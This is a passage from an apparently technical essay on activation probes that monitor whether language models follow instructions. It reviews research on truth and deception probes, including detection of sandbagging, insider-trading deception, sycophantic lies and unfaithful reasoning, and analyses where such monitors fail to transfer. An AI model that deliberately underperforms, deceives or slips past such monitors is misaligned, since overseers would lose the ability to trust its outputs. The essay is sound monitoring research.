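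- A common direction exists, but training on keywords alone found a different one.
- The probe relies on a nuisance whose relation to compliance reverses between the types.
- The labels for one of the types record something other than compliance.

### Too few cases

With 50 compliant and 50 violating cases, a chance-level AUROC has a standard error of 0.058 by the earlier formula, so an uninformative probe will score between 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of tests. That range includes Heo and colleagues' lowest figure for a held-out type (0.41) but not their highest (0.68). A test needs about 130 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an AUROC of 0.60 from 0.50. The five-type design has at least 1,200 of each, which would give a standard error of 0.012 if the cases were independent.

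*The Truth Was Never Gone* has an example where the label is compliance itself. A model was told to deceive rivals, so answering falsely counted as compliance. The probes had learned to distinguish honest instructions from deceptive ones, with one wording held out at a time. Only two of the five held-out wordings had at least 25 compliant and 25 noncompliant trials, and the AUROCs for compliance on these were 0.607 and 0.080. With 25 of each, the standard error is 0.082, so the first result is compatible with chance and the second is five standard errors below chance. Averaging them to 0.34 would hide this difference.

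The formula assumes a fixed probe and a single test. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, looked for signs that a model's written reasoning wasn't what produced its answer. For correct answers by Llama-3.1-8B, they had 26 unfaithful cases and 137 faithful ones, and their best probe scored 0.759. The formula puts that more than four standard errors above chance. But they had picked the best of many layers, and when they repeated the selection with shuffled labels, the p-value was 0.19. (That test used a more conservative version of the probe, which scored 0.679.)

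A small sample can also hide a real signal. In the same study, the probe scored 0.616 on Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers, which was not significant. A probe trained on a different dataset did transfer to those cases at a significant level, so the signal was probably there.

### A signal at another layer or position

A failed transfer is little evidence about whether two constraint types share a compliance signal unless the new type has a readable signal at the layer and position being probed. Researchers can check this by training a probe on the new type at that same layer and position. If that probe also fails despite plenty of training cases, they should search for a signal elsewhere in the network before comparing the types.

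Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) show in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that whether a probe transfers can depend heavily on its layer. They trained truth probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes from layer 4 onwards were almost perfect on the plain statements. On the negated ones, probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs near 0, while those from the middle layers transferred well. A study of one layer could therefore have found either a near-complete reversal or good transfer, and nobody could have predicted which from the probe's accuracy on the plain statements.

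The best layer to probe also differs between tasks. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became readable at much later layers for arithmetic than for simple facts. Constraint types may differ in the same way, since checking a word limit takes counting and checking for commas doesn't. Giving a probe more layers to read doesn't reliably solve this. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found that access to more layers did not always help when the test contained kinds of lies absent from training.

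A change in response format can cause the same problem, because the last token of a long answer plays a different role from the last token of a short one. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) built a direction from 50 multiple-choice questions with short answers and used it to choose among five free-form answers to each trivia question. The selected answer was correct 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for a perfect chooser. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the failure to the format, but they did not test whether training on answers in the matching format would fix it.

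### A ranking that transfers without its cut-off

A shifted intercept leaves the AUROC within the new type high but lowers accuracy at the old cut-off. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested several kinds of probe on 29 datasets, leaving each out of training in turn. Seven of the datasets contained both classes. A small neural network averaged an AUROC of 0.844 within those seven, but only 0.747 when the researchers ranked all their cases together. A linear probe scored 0.845 on the combined ranking. The combined figure alone would make it look as if the network had failed to transfer.

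*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) similarly reports that a truth direction for medical statements transferred across writing styles and specialties, but that the probe's raw outputs were severely miscalibrated.

### Two readings of the truth-probe results

If the sample is large and the layer is right, an AUROC near 0.5 within the new type is a reason to question whether the types share a signal. Researchers have debated this question for longer in work on truthfulness than in work on compliance.

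In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue that each task has its own direction. They trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct on seven question-answering datasets. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions, but there was little transfer to or from the biology and school mathematics datasets. The cosine similarity between most pairs of probes was below 0.5. They also fitted sparse probes, which set most weights to zero, and most pairs of these had less than 15% overlap in the activations they used.

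Their best evidence comes from training on several tasks. When they trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, performance dropped substantially in every domain. They then used the seventh task's labels to find the best weighted sum of the six single-task probes' directions, but the result still fell short of a probe trained on the seventh task. A more complex model, with 16 small networks and a learned rule for choosing among them, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

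Work on deception partly supports this view. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single universal probe improved the AUC by 0.032, while matching a probe to each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They matched the probes after seeing the results, which favours the second figure, but their tests on synthetic data suggest that the gain is achievable when the deception type is known in advance.

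*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* argues that failed transfer does not show that the signals are separate, because a probe trained on one domain may miss a direction that works for all of them. Its main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others but failed on two further datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One contained sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the user asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. But a single probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, including these two.

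Yoo and Skapars (2026) show in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* how ordinary training can miss a usable direction. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-played deception. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.706 on concealed insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. They then limited the probe to about 15 of the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most, still fitting its weights on role-play labels alone. This raised the AUROCs to 0.929 and 0.832, close to the 0.936 and 0.869 of probes trained on the target data.

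However, Yoo and Skapars used target labels to choose those directions. A role-play probe gives each of the 100 directions a positive or negative weight, and some of these signs will be right for the target by chance. Choosing those directions could produce a good score even if the role-play labels contributed nothing, so the experiment needs a control with shuffled role-play labels. Their other method avoids this problem because a language model, without seeing any target data, looked at examples for each direction and picked the directions that seemed likely to generalise. With this method, the AUROC rose to 0.881 on insider trading but only to 0.662 on sandbagging.

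### Weighing the two readings

The geometric evidence for separate directions is weaker than it looks because probes with a plain cosine of zero can give nearly identical scores, as shown earlier. Sparse probes with no overlap can do the same if some activations duplicate others. Armstrong and colleagues also interpret low cosines as evidence of separate signals, but their data contain a counterexample. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the directions for science and biology questions had a cosine below 0.16, yet the science direction was 20 percentage points more accurate on biology questions than the model's answer probabilities.

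Small samples also push cosines towards zero. Suppose a type's true difference of means has length 6, each of 4,096 independent activations has a standard deviation of 1 within a class, and a study estimates the direction from 50 compliant and 50 violating cases. Two estimates of the same direction from separate samples of this size would have an expected cosine of only about 0.18. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) deals with this by comparing the angles between domains with the angles between two halves of a single dataset.

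*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that the covariance-weighted cosine predicts transfer with an R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for the plain cosine. This is good evidence about which cosine to use, but not about whether a common direction exists. As derived earlier, transfer AUROC depends only on the weighted cosine and the strength of the signal in the target. Every domain tested had a strong signal, so a close fit was likely whether or not there is a common direction.

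The two studies also use different labels. Azizian and colleagues labeled whether the model's own answer was correct, which a probe can predict partly from how hard the question was. The five main datasets in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* contain true and false statements written in advance. The model may represent difficulty differently in arithmetic and biology even if it represents false statements the same way in both. Forecast and recognition probes differ in a similar way, so a failure of one kind to transfer is weak evidence about whether the other would.

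### Separating general from specific directions

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that general and specific directions coexist. It separates them with a procedure called Stratified INLP, after iterative nullspace projection. Like Rocchetti and Ferrara's method, it erases one direction after another, but it starts with those that all domains share:

1. Train a probe on all the domains together, scale its direction v to length 1, and replace the activations h with h − (v·h)v. Repeating this gives several perpendicular directions that work across domains.
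2. Do the same for subsets of the domains, to remove directions that only some of them share.
3. Train probes on each domain separately using the remaining activations, and test them on their own domain and on the others.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. The directions from the last step were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in most others. The researchers also erased the information about one kind of truth at a time and retrained the probes. The retrained probes were still accurate on their own domains but now transferred to only some other domains, which suggests that many directions are shared by a few domains rather than by all or only one.

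The same procedure would work for constraint types. Each type should contribute equal numbers of compliant and violating responses, and each type's average activation should be subtracted first so that different intercepts don't hurt the pooled probe's performance. Natural subsets are rules about counts, surface form and manner, and researchers should fix these before looking at any results. The paper's text and figure captions give different numbers for how many directions were removed, so a compliance study needs its own stopping rule. One option is to end each stage when a new probe does no better on held-out tasks and wordings than probes trained on labels shuffled within each type.

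If probes for single constraint types still work after the general directions are removed, those types have signals of their own. The first stage is harder to interpret because a direction counts as general if it works on the same types it was trained on.

### Whether a pooled probe only combines separate signals

A pooled probe could do well on every constraint type by adding up unrelated signals. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* raises this possibility after finding that steering along most domain-specific directions made a model favour correct answers more strongly, while steering along the general direction had the opposite effect.

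A calculation shows why success on the training types can't settle the matter. Suppose scores along every direction have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. In model A, compliance moves the activations by 2 along a common direction and by 4 along a direction specific to the constraint type. In model B, it moves them by 6 along the specific direction, and there is no common one. If all these directions are perpendicular and each probe uses the average difference between compliant and violating cases, the AUROCs are:

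| Training | Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five types | The same five types | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| One type | Another type | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Five types | A sixth type | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Ten types | An eleventh type | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Pooled probes look identical on the types they were trained on, whether or not there is a common direction. On a held-out type, the AUROC rises with the number of training types if there is a common direction and stays at 0.50 if there isn't. The five-type design and its six indicator probes cover 11 constraint types, enough to plot AUROC against the number of training types. The total number of training cases should stay constant as types are added, so that extra data can't explain a rise. Closely related types, such as requiring a keyword and forbidding one, should be held out together.

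Azizian and colleagues give another argument for separate signals, based on their finding that a probe trained on all seven tasks did about as well as one made by adding the weights of the seven single-task probes. They reason that overlapping directions would have interfered with one another when added. But the result is evidence only against directions that conflict. Overlapping directions that point the same way reinforce each other, so adding them would work in model A too.

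Probes do worse in published tests on held-out domains than in the pooled results. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on four kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.62 on sycophantic lies in the 70-billion-parameter chat model and 0.59 in an 8-billion-parameter one. The AUROC was 0.74 in both corresponding base models, which had not been trained as assistants. Part of the failure therefore seems to come from chat training, which could also affect compliance signals.

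In Azizian and colleagues' study, training on six tasks did not give good transfer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* cites earlier work in which training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer, as the curve for model A predicts. Some properties may need far fewer. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that a direction for whether a model agrees with a stated opinion, trained on four domains, transferred to a fifth. For truthfulness, the evidence favours a weak common signal alongside stronger specific ones. Nobody appears to have plotted the curve for compliance.

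### When transfer falls below chance

An AUROC well below 0.5 is incompatible with having no signal. The usual cause is a cue whose relation to the label has reversed.

Response length could make a compliance probe fail to transfer even when both rules share the same compliance signal. Long responses tend to satisfy "at least 400 words" and violate "at most 50 words". Suppose the scores of a probe trained on the first rule have noise with a standard deviation of 1, and compliance itself raises the score by 1 under both rules. If length raises the score of compliant responses by another 2 under the first rule and lowers it by 2 under the second, the AUROC is 0.98 on the first rule and 0.24 on the second.

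If length contributed 1 point instead of 2, the two effects would cancel under the second rule and the AUROC would be exactly 0.50. A chance-level result can therefore occur despite a common signal, so researchers should look for reversed cues even when no result is below chance.

In the dishonest-person dataset from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the user asks for false statements, so true statements count as lies and the labels in effect record compliance with the request. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truth. Reversing the labels gives about 0.72, so the probe had learned something related to truth, but with the opposite sign.

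Deception probes can also reverse. An informal replication in 2026 trained probes on role-played deception in five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. When tested on sandbagging, the probes had AUROCs from 0.16 to 0.27, well below the chance level of 0.5, with standard errors below 0.02. They may have relied on format, since the role-play data were free-form dialogues and the sandbagging data were multiple-choice answers, but the replication did not identify the cue. The average AUROC across all 30 transfers between datasets was 0.468, which is close to chance and does not show these reversals.

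In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five models, the replication got an AUROC of 0.157, while Yoo and Skapars got 0.606 for the same transfer. Yoo and Skapars used layer 15 of 32. The replication used a layer just over a quarter of the way through the network, within the range where Poulis and colleagues saw complete reversal on negated statements. The difference in results is consistent with a surface cue that dominates early layers and matters less in later ones, although other differences between the two studies could also have contributed.

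Researchers can confirm that a cue is responsible by building a test set in which only that cue varies. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (2025) did this for detectors of machine-generated text, removing differences in meaning and domain so that only the suspected feature could separate the classes. An AUROC far from 0.5 on such a set shows that the detector relies on the feature, and whether the AUROC is above or below 0.5 shows the direction. To test for length, the set could contain long and short responses to prompts that have no length rule. A probe that scores the long responses higher should do badly on maximum-length constraints.

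Multiplying the scores by −1 would turn 0.157 into 0.843, but knowing when to do so requires labelled cases of the new type, and the earlier monitoring example has none for the subscription rule.

A reversal can also come from refitting the probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* compared 14 variants of a system prompt in the same model. When the researchers trained a new truth probe for each variant, the AUROCs on deceptive trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe trained on a reference prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same variants. On the variant with the largest gap, both probes were perfect on honest trials, but on deceptive trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986. Keeping one probe fixed isn't always better, because another fixed probe fell to 0.282 on a related task where new probes reached 1.000. A compliance study that compares wordings should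 report results from both fixed and refitted probes.

### Labels and training data made to order

Violations are scarce for many constraint types, so researchers may want to create them artificially. Angdembay and colleagues tested two ways of creating unfaithful reasoning. The cleaner method was to give a model the correct answer and tell it to write a justification. Probes could distinguish these justifications from genuine solutions in all seven models tested. In the messier method, the user hinted at an answer, and the researchers kept cases where the model had previously been wrong, now gave the hinted answer and never mentioned the hint.

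They then tested whether probes trained on each set could detect the unfaithful reasoning that human annotators had marked in wrong answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on the clean data had an average AUROC of 0.431 across layers, and those trained on the hint data had 0.616. A probe trained on the hint labels but reading only the question scored 0.413, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the better result. In Qwen2.5-7B, hint data from mathematics problems did not transfer, but hint data from logic problems did. The effects are modest, but the clean dataset, which was the easiest to control, was the worst substitute for the unfaithful reasoning that annotators had marked.

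For compliance, the equivalent shortcut is to label responses by whether the prompt contained the instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* gives a formula for the same shortcut in deception research. Adapted to compliance, these labels agree with actual compliance at a rate of

½[r₁ + (1 − r₀)]

where r₁ is the share of responses that satisfy the constraint when the prompt contains it, r₀ is the share when it doesn't, and each kind of prompt supplies half the cases. If 99% of responses are formal when the user asks for a formal tone and 40% are formal anyway, the agreement is 79.5%. About a fifth of the labels are wrong, and a probe can fit them all by detecting the request. Its failure on another constraint type would then say nothing about whether compliance transfers.

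Responses written by other models carry a similar risk. Whatever the source of the manufactured violations, researchers can collect a small set of natural violations for one constraint type and check whether a probe trained on manufactured violations of that type detects them. If it doesn't, there is no reason to expect transfer to another type. Ideally they would also train on the natural violations and test on the manufactured ones, as *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) did for spontaneous and instructed deception.

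### Reading the result of a transfer test

These observations narrow down why a probe failed on a new constraint type. More than one row can apply.

| Observation | Explanation it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC within two standard errors of 0.5, with a wide margin of error | Too few cases | Everything else |
| A probe trained on the new type also fails here but works at another layer or token | Different layer or position | Whether the types share a signal where both are readable |
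| AUROC within the new type is high, but the old cut-off gives many errors | Shifted intercept | Whether the shared signal is compliance |
| Results improve with verified labels or natural violations | Labels recorded another construct | Whether the corrected probe transfers to further types |
| AUROC is reliably below 0.5, and the probe separates texts that differ only in the suspected cue | A nuisance that changes sign | Whether a common signal lies underneath |
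| AUROC on held-out types rises as training covers more types | A common direction that training on one type missed | Whether that direction measures compliance or something like fluency |
| Probes trained on each type work, but AUROC on held-out types stays at 0.5 with a narrow margin of error, and no cue reverses | No shared linear signal at that layer and position | Nonlinear signals and untested constraint types |

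## What to do and what to claim when invariance fails

A probe whose scores aren't comparable across constraint types may still be good enough for some purposes. Picking the best of several responses to one prompt only requires the probe to rank responses within a single type. An alarm with one cut-off for every type requires much more, because a given score has to indicate the same level of compliance in each type.

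### What each level of invariance permits

The factor models described earlier stop at equal intercepts. In *Does strict invariance matter?*, Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) list a further level, strict invariance, which also requires each indicator to have the same error variance in every group. Researchers often skip that test because they only want to compare group averages, for which scalar invariance is usually enough.

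Equal loadings and intercepts don't guarantee that an alarm will miss the same share of violations in each constraint type. Suppose violations have an average score of 0 in two types, and the alarm goes off for scores below 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in one type and 2 in the other, the alarm misses 16% of violations in the first and 31% in the second.

| Evidence | Claim it permits | Example |
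|---|---|---|
| AUROC well above 0.5 within a type | The probe ranks responses of that type | Choosing among several drafts of one reply |
| Same structure in every type (configural) | The probes share a single factor within each type | Giving each type its own factor score |
| Equal loadings as well (metric) | A one-point difference within a type means the same difference in compliance everywhere | Finding that an update improved keyword rules twice as much as tone |
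| Equal intercepts as well (scalar) | Average scores reflect average compliance in every type | Finding that a model follows keyword rules better than tone requests |
| Equal error variances as well (strict) | One cut-off has the same error rates for equally compliant responses | Using one alarm for all types |

The last four rows assume that the common factor is compliance. They also assume that no shift or loss of sensitivity affects all the probes together, since a factor model can't detect either.

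Researchers should fit these models to the raw scores rather than first converting each score to "alarm" or "no alarm". Tse and colleagues show that scalar invariance doesn't justify comparing factor averages when the items have only two possible answers.

### Repairs that need data from each type

If a probe still orders responses correctly on a new constraint type but its zero point shifts, the simplest fix is to set a separate threshold for each type. Suppose researchers want to catch 95% of violations and have 50 labelled violations of the new type. They can set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores, but because of sampling error it will catch somewhere between 86% and 99% of violations. If they can assume that the scores have the same spread as in a type they know well, they only need to estimate the average, and the range narrows to between 91% and 97%.

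Equal loadings also let researchers set a threshold for a new type without examples of violations. If compliant responses score 2 points above violations in every type, the average score of compliant responses is enough. For a type that the model nearly always follows, researchers hardly need labels either, because at 95% compliance the average of all responses is only 0.1 points below the average of the compliant ones. However, they can't check the 2-point gap in the new type without some violations. They should also set the threshold only once, because a threshold they kept recalculating would fall along with the scores if compliance collapsed.

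Training a separate probe for each constraint type also deals with unequal loadings. This requires compliant and violating cases of every type, and the monitoring system has to recognise which constraint each prompt contains. The probes' scores are not on a common scale until researchers convert them into calibrated probabilities.

With partial invariance, researchers adjust the factor model and leave the probes unchanged. They keep each probe's intercept equal across the constraint types where the data support it and let the other intercepts differ. For example, if the title probe scores tone requests too high, they give it a separate intercept for tone, and the other five probes keep the types on a common scale.

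Zheng tested this repair on simulated questionnaires. Each dataset had 1,000 respondents in two groups whose average trait levels differed by 0.2, and four of the eight items had shifted answer thresholds in one group. The partial model came closest to the true difference in nearly all conditions. But Zheng specified in the model which four items were unshifted, and calculated the plain average used for comparison from the four shifted ones. In the real surveys, the items chosen as anchors failed a test of equal thresholds in three of four cases.

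Researchers with real data have to find the sound items themselves, and Lai (2021) warns that flagging the wrong ones can add bias and variability. With more than two constraint types, different comparisons may also depend on different probes. For example, keywords and word limits might share five trusted probes, while keywords and tone share only two.

### Wider coverage and how much data it takes

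None of these repairs helps with a constraint type for which there are no data. A single probe trained on pooled data from several types might help, if the training covers enough types. A variant is to average directions trained separately on each type. This has worked for steering, but nobody appears to have tested whether it gives scores that are comparable across types.

Two papers posted in October 2026 measure how much data probes need. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT to detect whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply is harmful to a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The probes were trained on 10 to 590 conversations written by other language models and tested on 14 sets of held-out conversations. Checkervarty fitted a curve to each set of results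 to estimate the half-gain size, the number of training samples that gives half of the total improvement. The median was 22 for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, but 164 for following instructions.

The instruction tests covered six kinds of failure, such as refusing a harmless request, contradicting a supplied document, or answering an earlier question again. These are ways of failing rather than constraint types like keywords or length, so the results are only an analogy for transfer between constraint types. Checkervarty compared training on the tested kind of failure, on all six kinds, and on the other five. The medians below are for generated samples, with medians for real samples in brackets.

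| | Follows the instruction | Harmful reply | High-stakes situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, same kind only | 11 (17) | 7 (9) | 7 (12) |
| Half-gain size, all kinds together | 117 (75) | 18 (20) | 8 (16) |
| Share of the improvement left without the tested kind | 67% (51%) | 90% (76%) | 95% (95%) |
| AUROC when trained on one kind and tested on the others | 0.80 (0.59) | 0.86 (0.75) | 0.98 (0.87) |

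A probe for one kind of instruction failure needs only slightly more data than a probe for one kind of harmful reply. The main difference is that samples of other instruction failures help the first probe much less than samples of other harmful replies help the second. Checkervarty attributes 79% of the gap in data needs to this weaker transfer on generated samples and 66% on real ones.

The directions for the different kinds were about equally close to perpendicular for all three properties, including high-stakes situations, where transfer was almost complete. This is another reason not to infer separate signals from a low plain cosine.

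Asking the generators for varied instructions worked less well than describing the six kinds of failure to them. When the prompts asked for many sorts of instruction, including format and length limits, summaries and translations, but didn't describe the failures, the mean AUROC with 590 samples was 0.71. It was 0.84 when the prompts described them.

The real samples give a rough indication of whether training on more kinds of failure helps a probe detect a new kind. Probes trained on one kind had a median AUROC of 0.63 on held-out conversations of the other kinds. Training on every kind except the tested one gave 51% of the full improvement, which would be an AUROC of about 0.75 if the curve starts at chance. A weak common signal would produce such a rise, but the larger training sets also had about five times as many samples, which could explain part of it.

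For planning a dataset, Checkervarty offers a rule of thumb for how many times more samples a mixed set needs than a single kind:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

K is the number of kinds, and T is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. If T is 1, samples of any kind can replace samples of any other, and R is 1. If T is 0.5, every kind needs its own samples, and R is K. The five-type design and its indicator probes involve 11 constraint types, so with a T of 0.55, R would be 10. At 7 to 17 samples per kind, getting half of the improvement would take 70 to 170 samples, and getting most of the rest would take several times as many. The rule's estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of 14 real test sets and 8 of 13 generated ones.

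For many constraint types, a shortage of violations limits probe training. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers with only 1 to 10 examples of the rare class. Compared with training on equal numbers of each class, adding examples of the common class raised the best probes' AUC by 0.045 for spam (1,750 examples) and 0.055 for honesty (340 examples). With 50 to 150 rare examples, the gain was at most 0.007. Doubling the rare examples with text written by a language model raised AUC by 0.026, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse.

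For a tone request that a model almost always follows, it therefore makes sense to train on ten violations and thousands of compliant replies rather than ten of each. The extra compliant replies may not help on new constraint types. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, adding examples of the common class slightly lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. A pooled probe also needs equal total weight on compliant and violating cases within each type, to avoid shifted intercepts.

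### One property or a sum of separate skills

Tests of invariance across types assume that compliance is a single property that causes the scores. Psychometricians call such a construct reflective and expect its indicators to correlate because they have a common cause. A formative construct is instead made up of its indicators. *Advancing Comparative Research* (Leitgöb, Kley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of socioeconomic status, which consists of income, occupation and education. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) uses the example of alcohol consumption, where someone's total intake is meaningful even if people who drink a lot of beer don't drink much wine.

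Compliance with a prompt that contains several constraints could be formative in the same way:

C = Σ w_g c_g

Here c_g is 1 if the response meets constraint g and 0 if it doesn't, and w_g is the weight researchers give that constraint. The c's don't have to correlate. A model could use unrelated mechanisms for keywords and word limits, and C would still be well defined. Expecting a keyword probe to have the same loading on tone requests would then be like expecting a count of beers to measure wine drinking. Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures*, calls comparability tests for formative constructs somewhat self-contradictory because they imitate levels of invariance that belong to reflective constructs.

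Invariance is still reasonable to require within each constraint type. For example, a probe's score on keyword constraints should mean the same thing across different tasks and different wordings of the rule.

Neither view fits all the evidence. Heo and colleagues' near-chance results on new types favour separate skills, as does the finding that reasoning improves compliance with some types and worsens it with others. The partial transfer in Checkervarty's real samples favours some common signal. Researchers should decide which kind of construct they mean before running the tests, and Leitgöb and colleagues want them to base that choice on causal reasoning rather than convenience. Researchers who call compliance formative only after their invariance test has failed are avoiding the result.

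A composite score is useful for summaries. Suppose three calibrated probes estimate that a response has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 of meeting its three constraints. The expected number met is 2.3, whether or not the outcomes are correlated. A developer can average this number over thousands of responses to compare two models or track one over time, as long as the mix of constraints stays the same. Correlations among the components can't validate such a score, so Leitgöb and colleagues turn to outside criteria that the construct should affect. For compliance, one such criterion could be how often users have to repeat a request.

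The composite is a poor basis for an alarm, because researchers can't tell from a total of two out of three whether the response left out a keyword or pressured a customer. Welzel (2016), in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, a reply published on a critic's blog, defends composites by arguing that different mixtures are interchangeable when equal totals produce the same outcomes. Here, equal totals clearly don't. Weighting each violation by its harm would help, but researchers would still have to calibrate the probability for each constraint type separately, using data from that type.

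### Is invariance necessary at all?

Welzel is on one side of a long dispute in survey research about whether group comparisons require invariance. Most of the dispute concerns measures of values and trust in different countries.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, argue that much non-invariance is an arithmetic effect of answer scales with a fixed top and bottom. If nearly everyone in one country picks the highest answer, the answers can hardly vary, so the items correlate less there even if people understand them the same way. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, later gave a mathematical proof.

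Raw probe scores have no upper limit, but probabilities can't exceed 1, so the same increase in score changes the probability less when the score is already high. Raising a score from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, while raising it from 4 to 6 raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.998. A study that analysed probabilities could therefore find unequal loadings even if the probe were invariant. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor models for ordered categories already handle bounded scales. For probes, the solution is to analyse the raw scores.

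Welzel and his co-authors also argue that non-invariance does little harm in practice, because their index of values was still related to other variables as expected. Bratt's results partly support this. In survey data from 546,954 people in 39 countries, simple country averages of trust were practically indistinguishable from factor scores that allowed for some non-invariance. Bratt cautions that simple averages can understate the uncertainty.

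Bratt also cites two other pairs of critics. Robitzsch and Lüdtke accept invariance tests as a way to learn about data quality, but they deny that the tests can replace the non-statistical work of showing that a measure is equivalent across groups. Funder and Gardiner worry that strict rules put researchers who collect data in several countries at a disadvantage compared with those who collect it only on their own campus. Probe research could have the same problem, because a study of one constraint type can't fail an invariance test across types. Reviewers who treat failure as disqualifying would therefore favor the narrowest studies.

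Meuleman and colleagues' best argument is that checking a measure against other variables already assumes that the measure is comparable across groups. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) agree with some of the criticism of relying on one statistical tool, but point out in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* that a measure can relate to other variables as expected and still be biased.

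Judged by correlation, the probe that scores type B 2 points too high works equally well in both types. Its scores correlate with the verifier's verdict at 0.71 in each when there are equal numbers of compliant and violating responses. But with one cut-off for both types, it misses far more violations in type B. Averaging doesn't help, because the average score of 1,000 responses has very little random noise but still contains the whole shift.

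### A monitor for an unseen constraint type

For constraint types with labels, both sides of the dispute can agree to measure the rates of missed violations and false alarms for each type at the cut-off actually in use, then run invariance tests to find out why the rates differ. If the error rates are acceptable, a failed invariance test is no reason to discard the probe.

This doesn't work for a rule like "do not pressure anyone into keeping a subscription", which has no labels. Welzel would treat two measures as equivalent if they produce the same outcomes, but nobody knows the outcomes for this rule. Leitgöb and colleagues distinguish generalising from a sample to its own population from extending a result to a different population. The second requires the additional assumption that the same mechanism produces the scores in both populations. A monitor for an unseen constraint type depends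 on that assumption, which invariance across the tested types supports but doesn't prove. The defenders therefore have their strongest case for rules without labels, which are also the hardest to test.

Uncertainty about the new type's intercept also leads to more false alarms if the probe must still catch most violations. Suppose violations average 0 and compliant responses average 2 in a typical type, with a noise standard deviation of 1, and intercepts vary between types with a standard deviation of 0.5. In a typical type, flagging responses that score below 1.64 catches 95% of violations but also flags 36% of compliant responses. To be 95% sure of catching that many violations in a new type, the cut-off has to be 2.47, which flags 68% of compliant responses in a typical type. Even this calculation assumes that the subscription rule differs from the tested types no more than they differ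 from one another.

A safer approach is to rank responses under the new rule by probe score and have people read the lowest-scoring ones. This needs no common cut-off, and the reviewers' verdicts become the first labels for that rule. They should also read a random sample of the remaining responses, because violations with high scores would otherwise be missed. If 300 randomly chosen responses contain no violations, the violation rate among the remaining responses is probably below 1%.

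### What a study should report

To let readers judge which claims a compliance probe supports, a study should report:

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Construct | Forecast, recognition or commitment, and whether compliance is one property or a sum of separate skills |
| Constraint types | Every type used in training and testing, with its compliance rate, number of violations and verifier error rate |
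| Phrasings | Number of wordings per type, which ones were new to the probe, and how much scores vary between them |
| AUROC within each type | The value and its standard error, next to that of a probe trained on the same type |
| Intercepts and slopes | Average and spread of scores for violations and for compliant responses, and error rates at the shared cut-off |
| Identity baseline | Performance on the same cases using only the constraint type and other prompt metadata |
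| Held-out types | A separate result for each one, with the number of types in training |
| Nuisances | How far the score moves when only length, fluency, truth or prompt wording changes |
| Intended use | Ranking within a type, comparing types, or an alarm, with the level of invariance tested |
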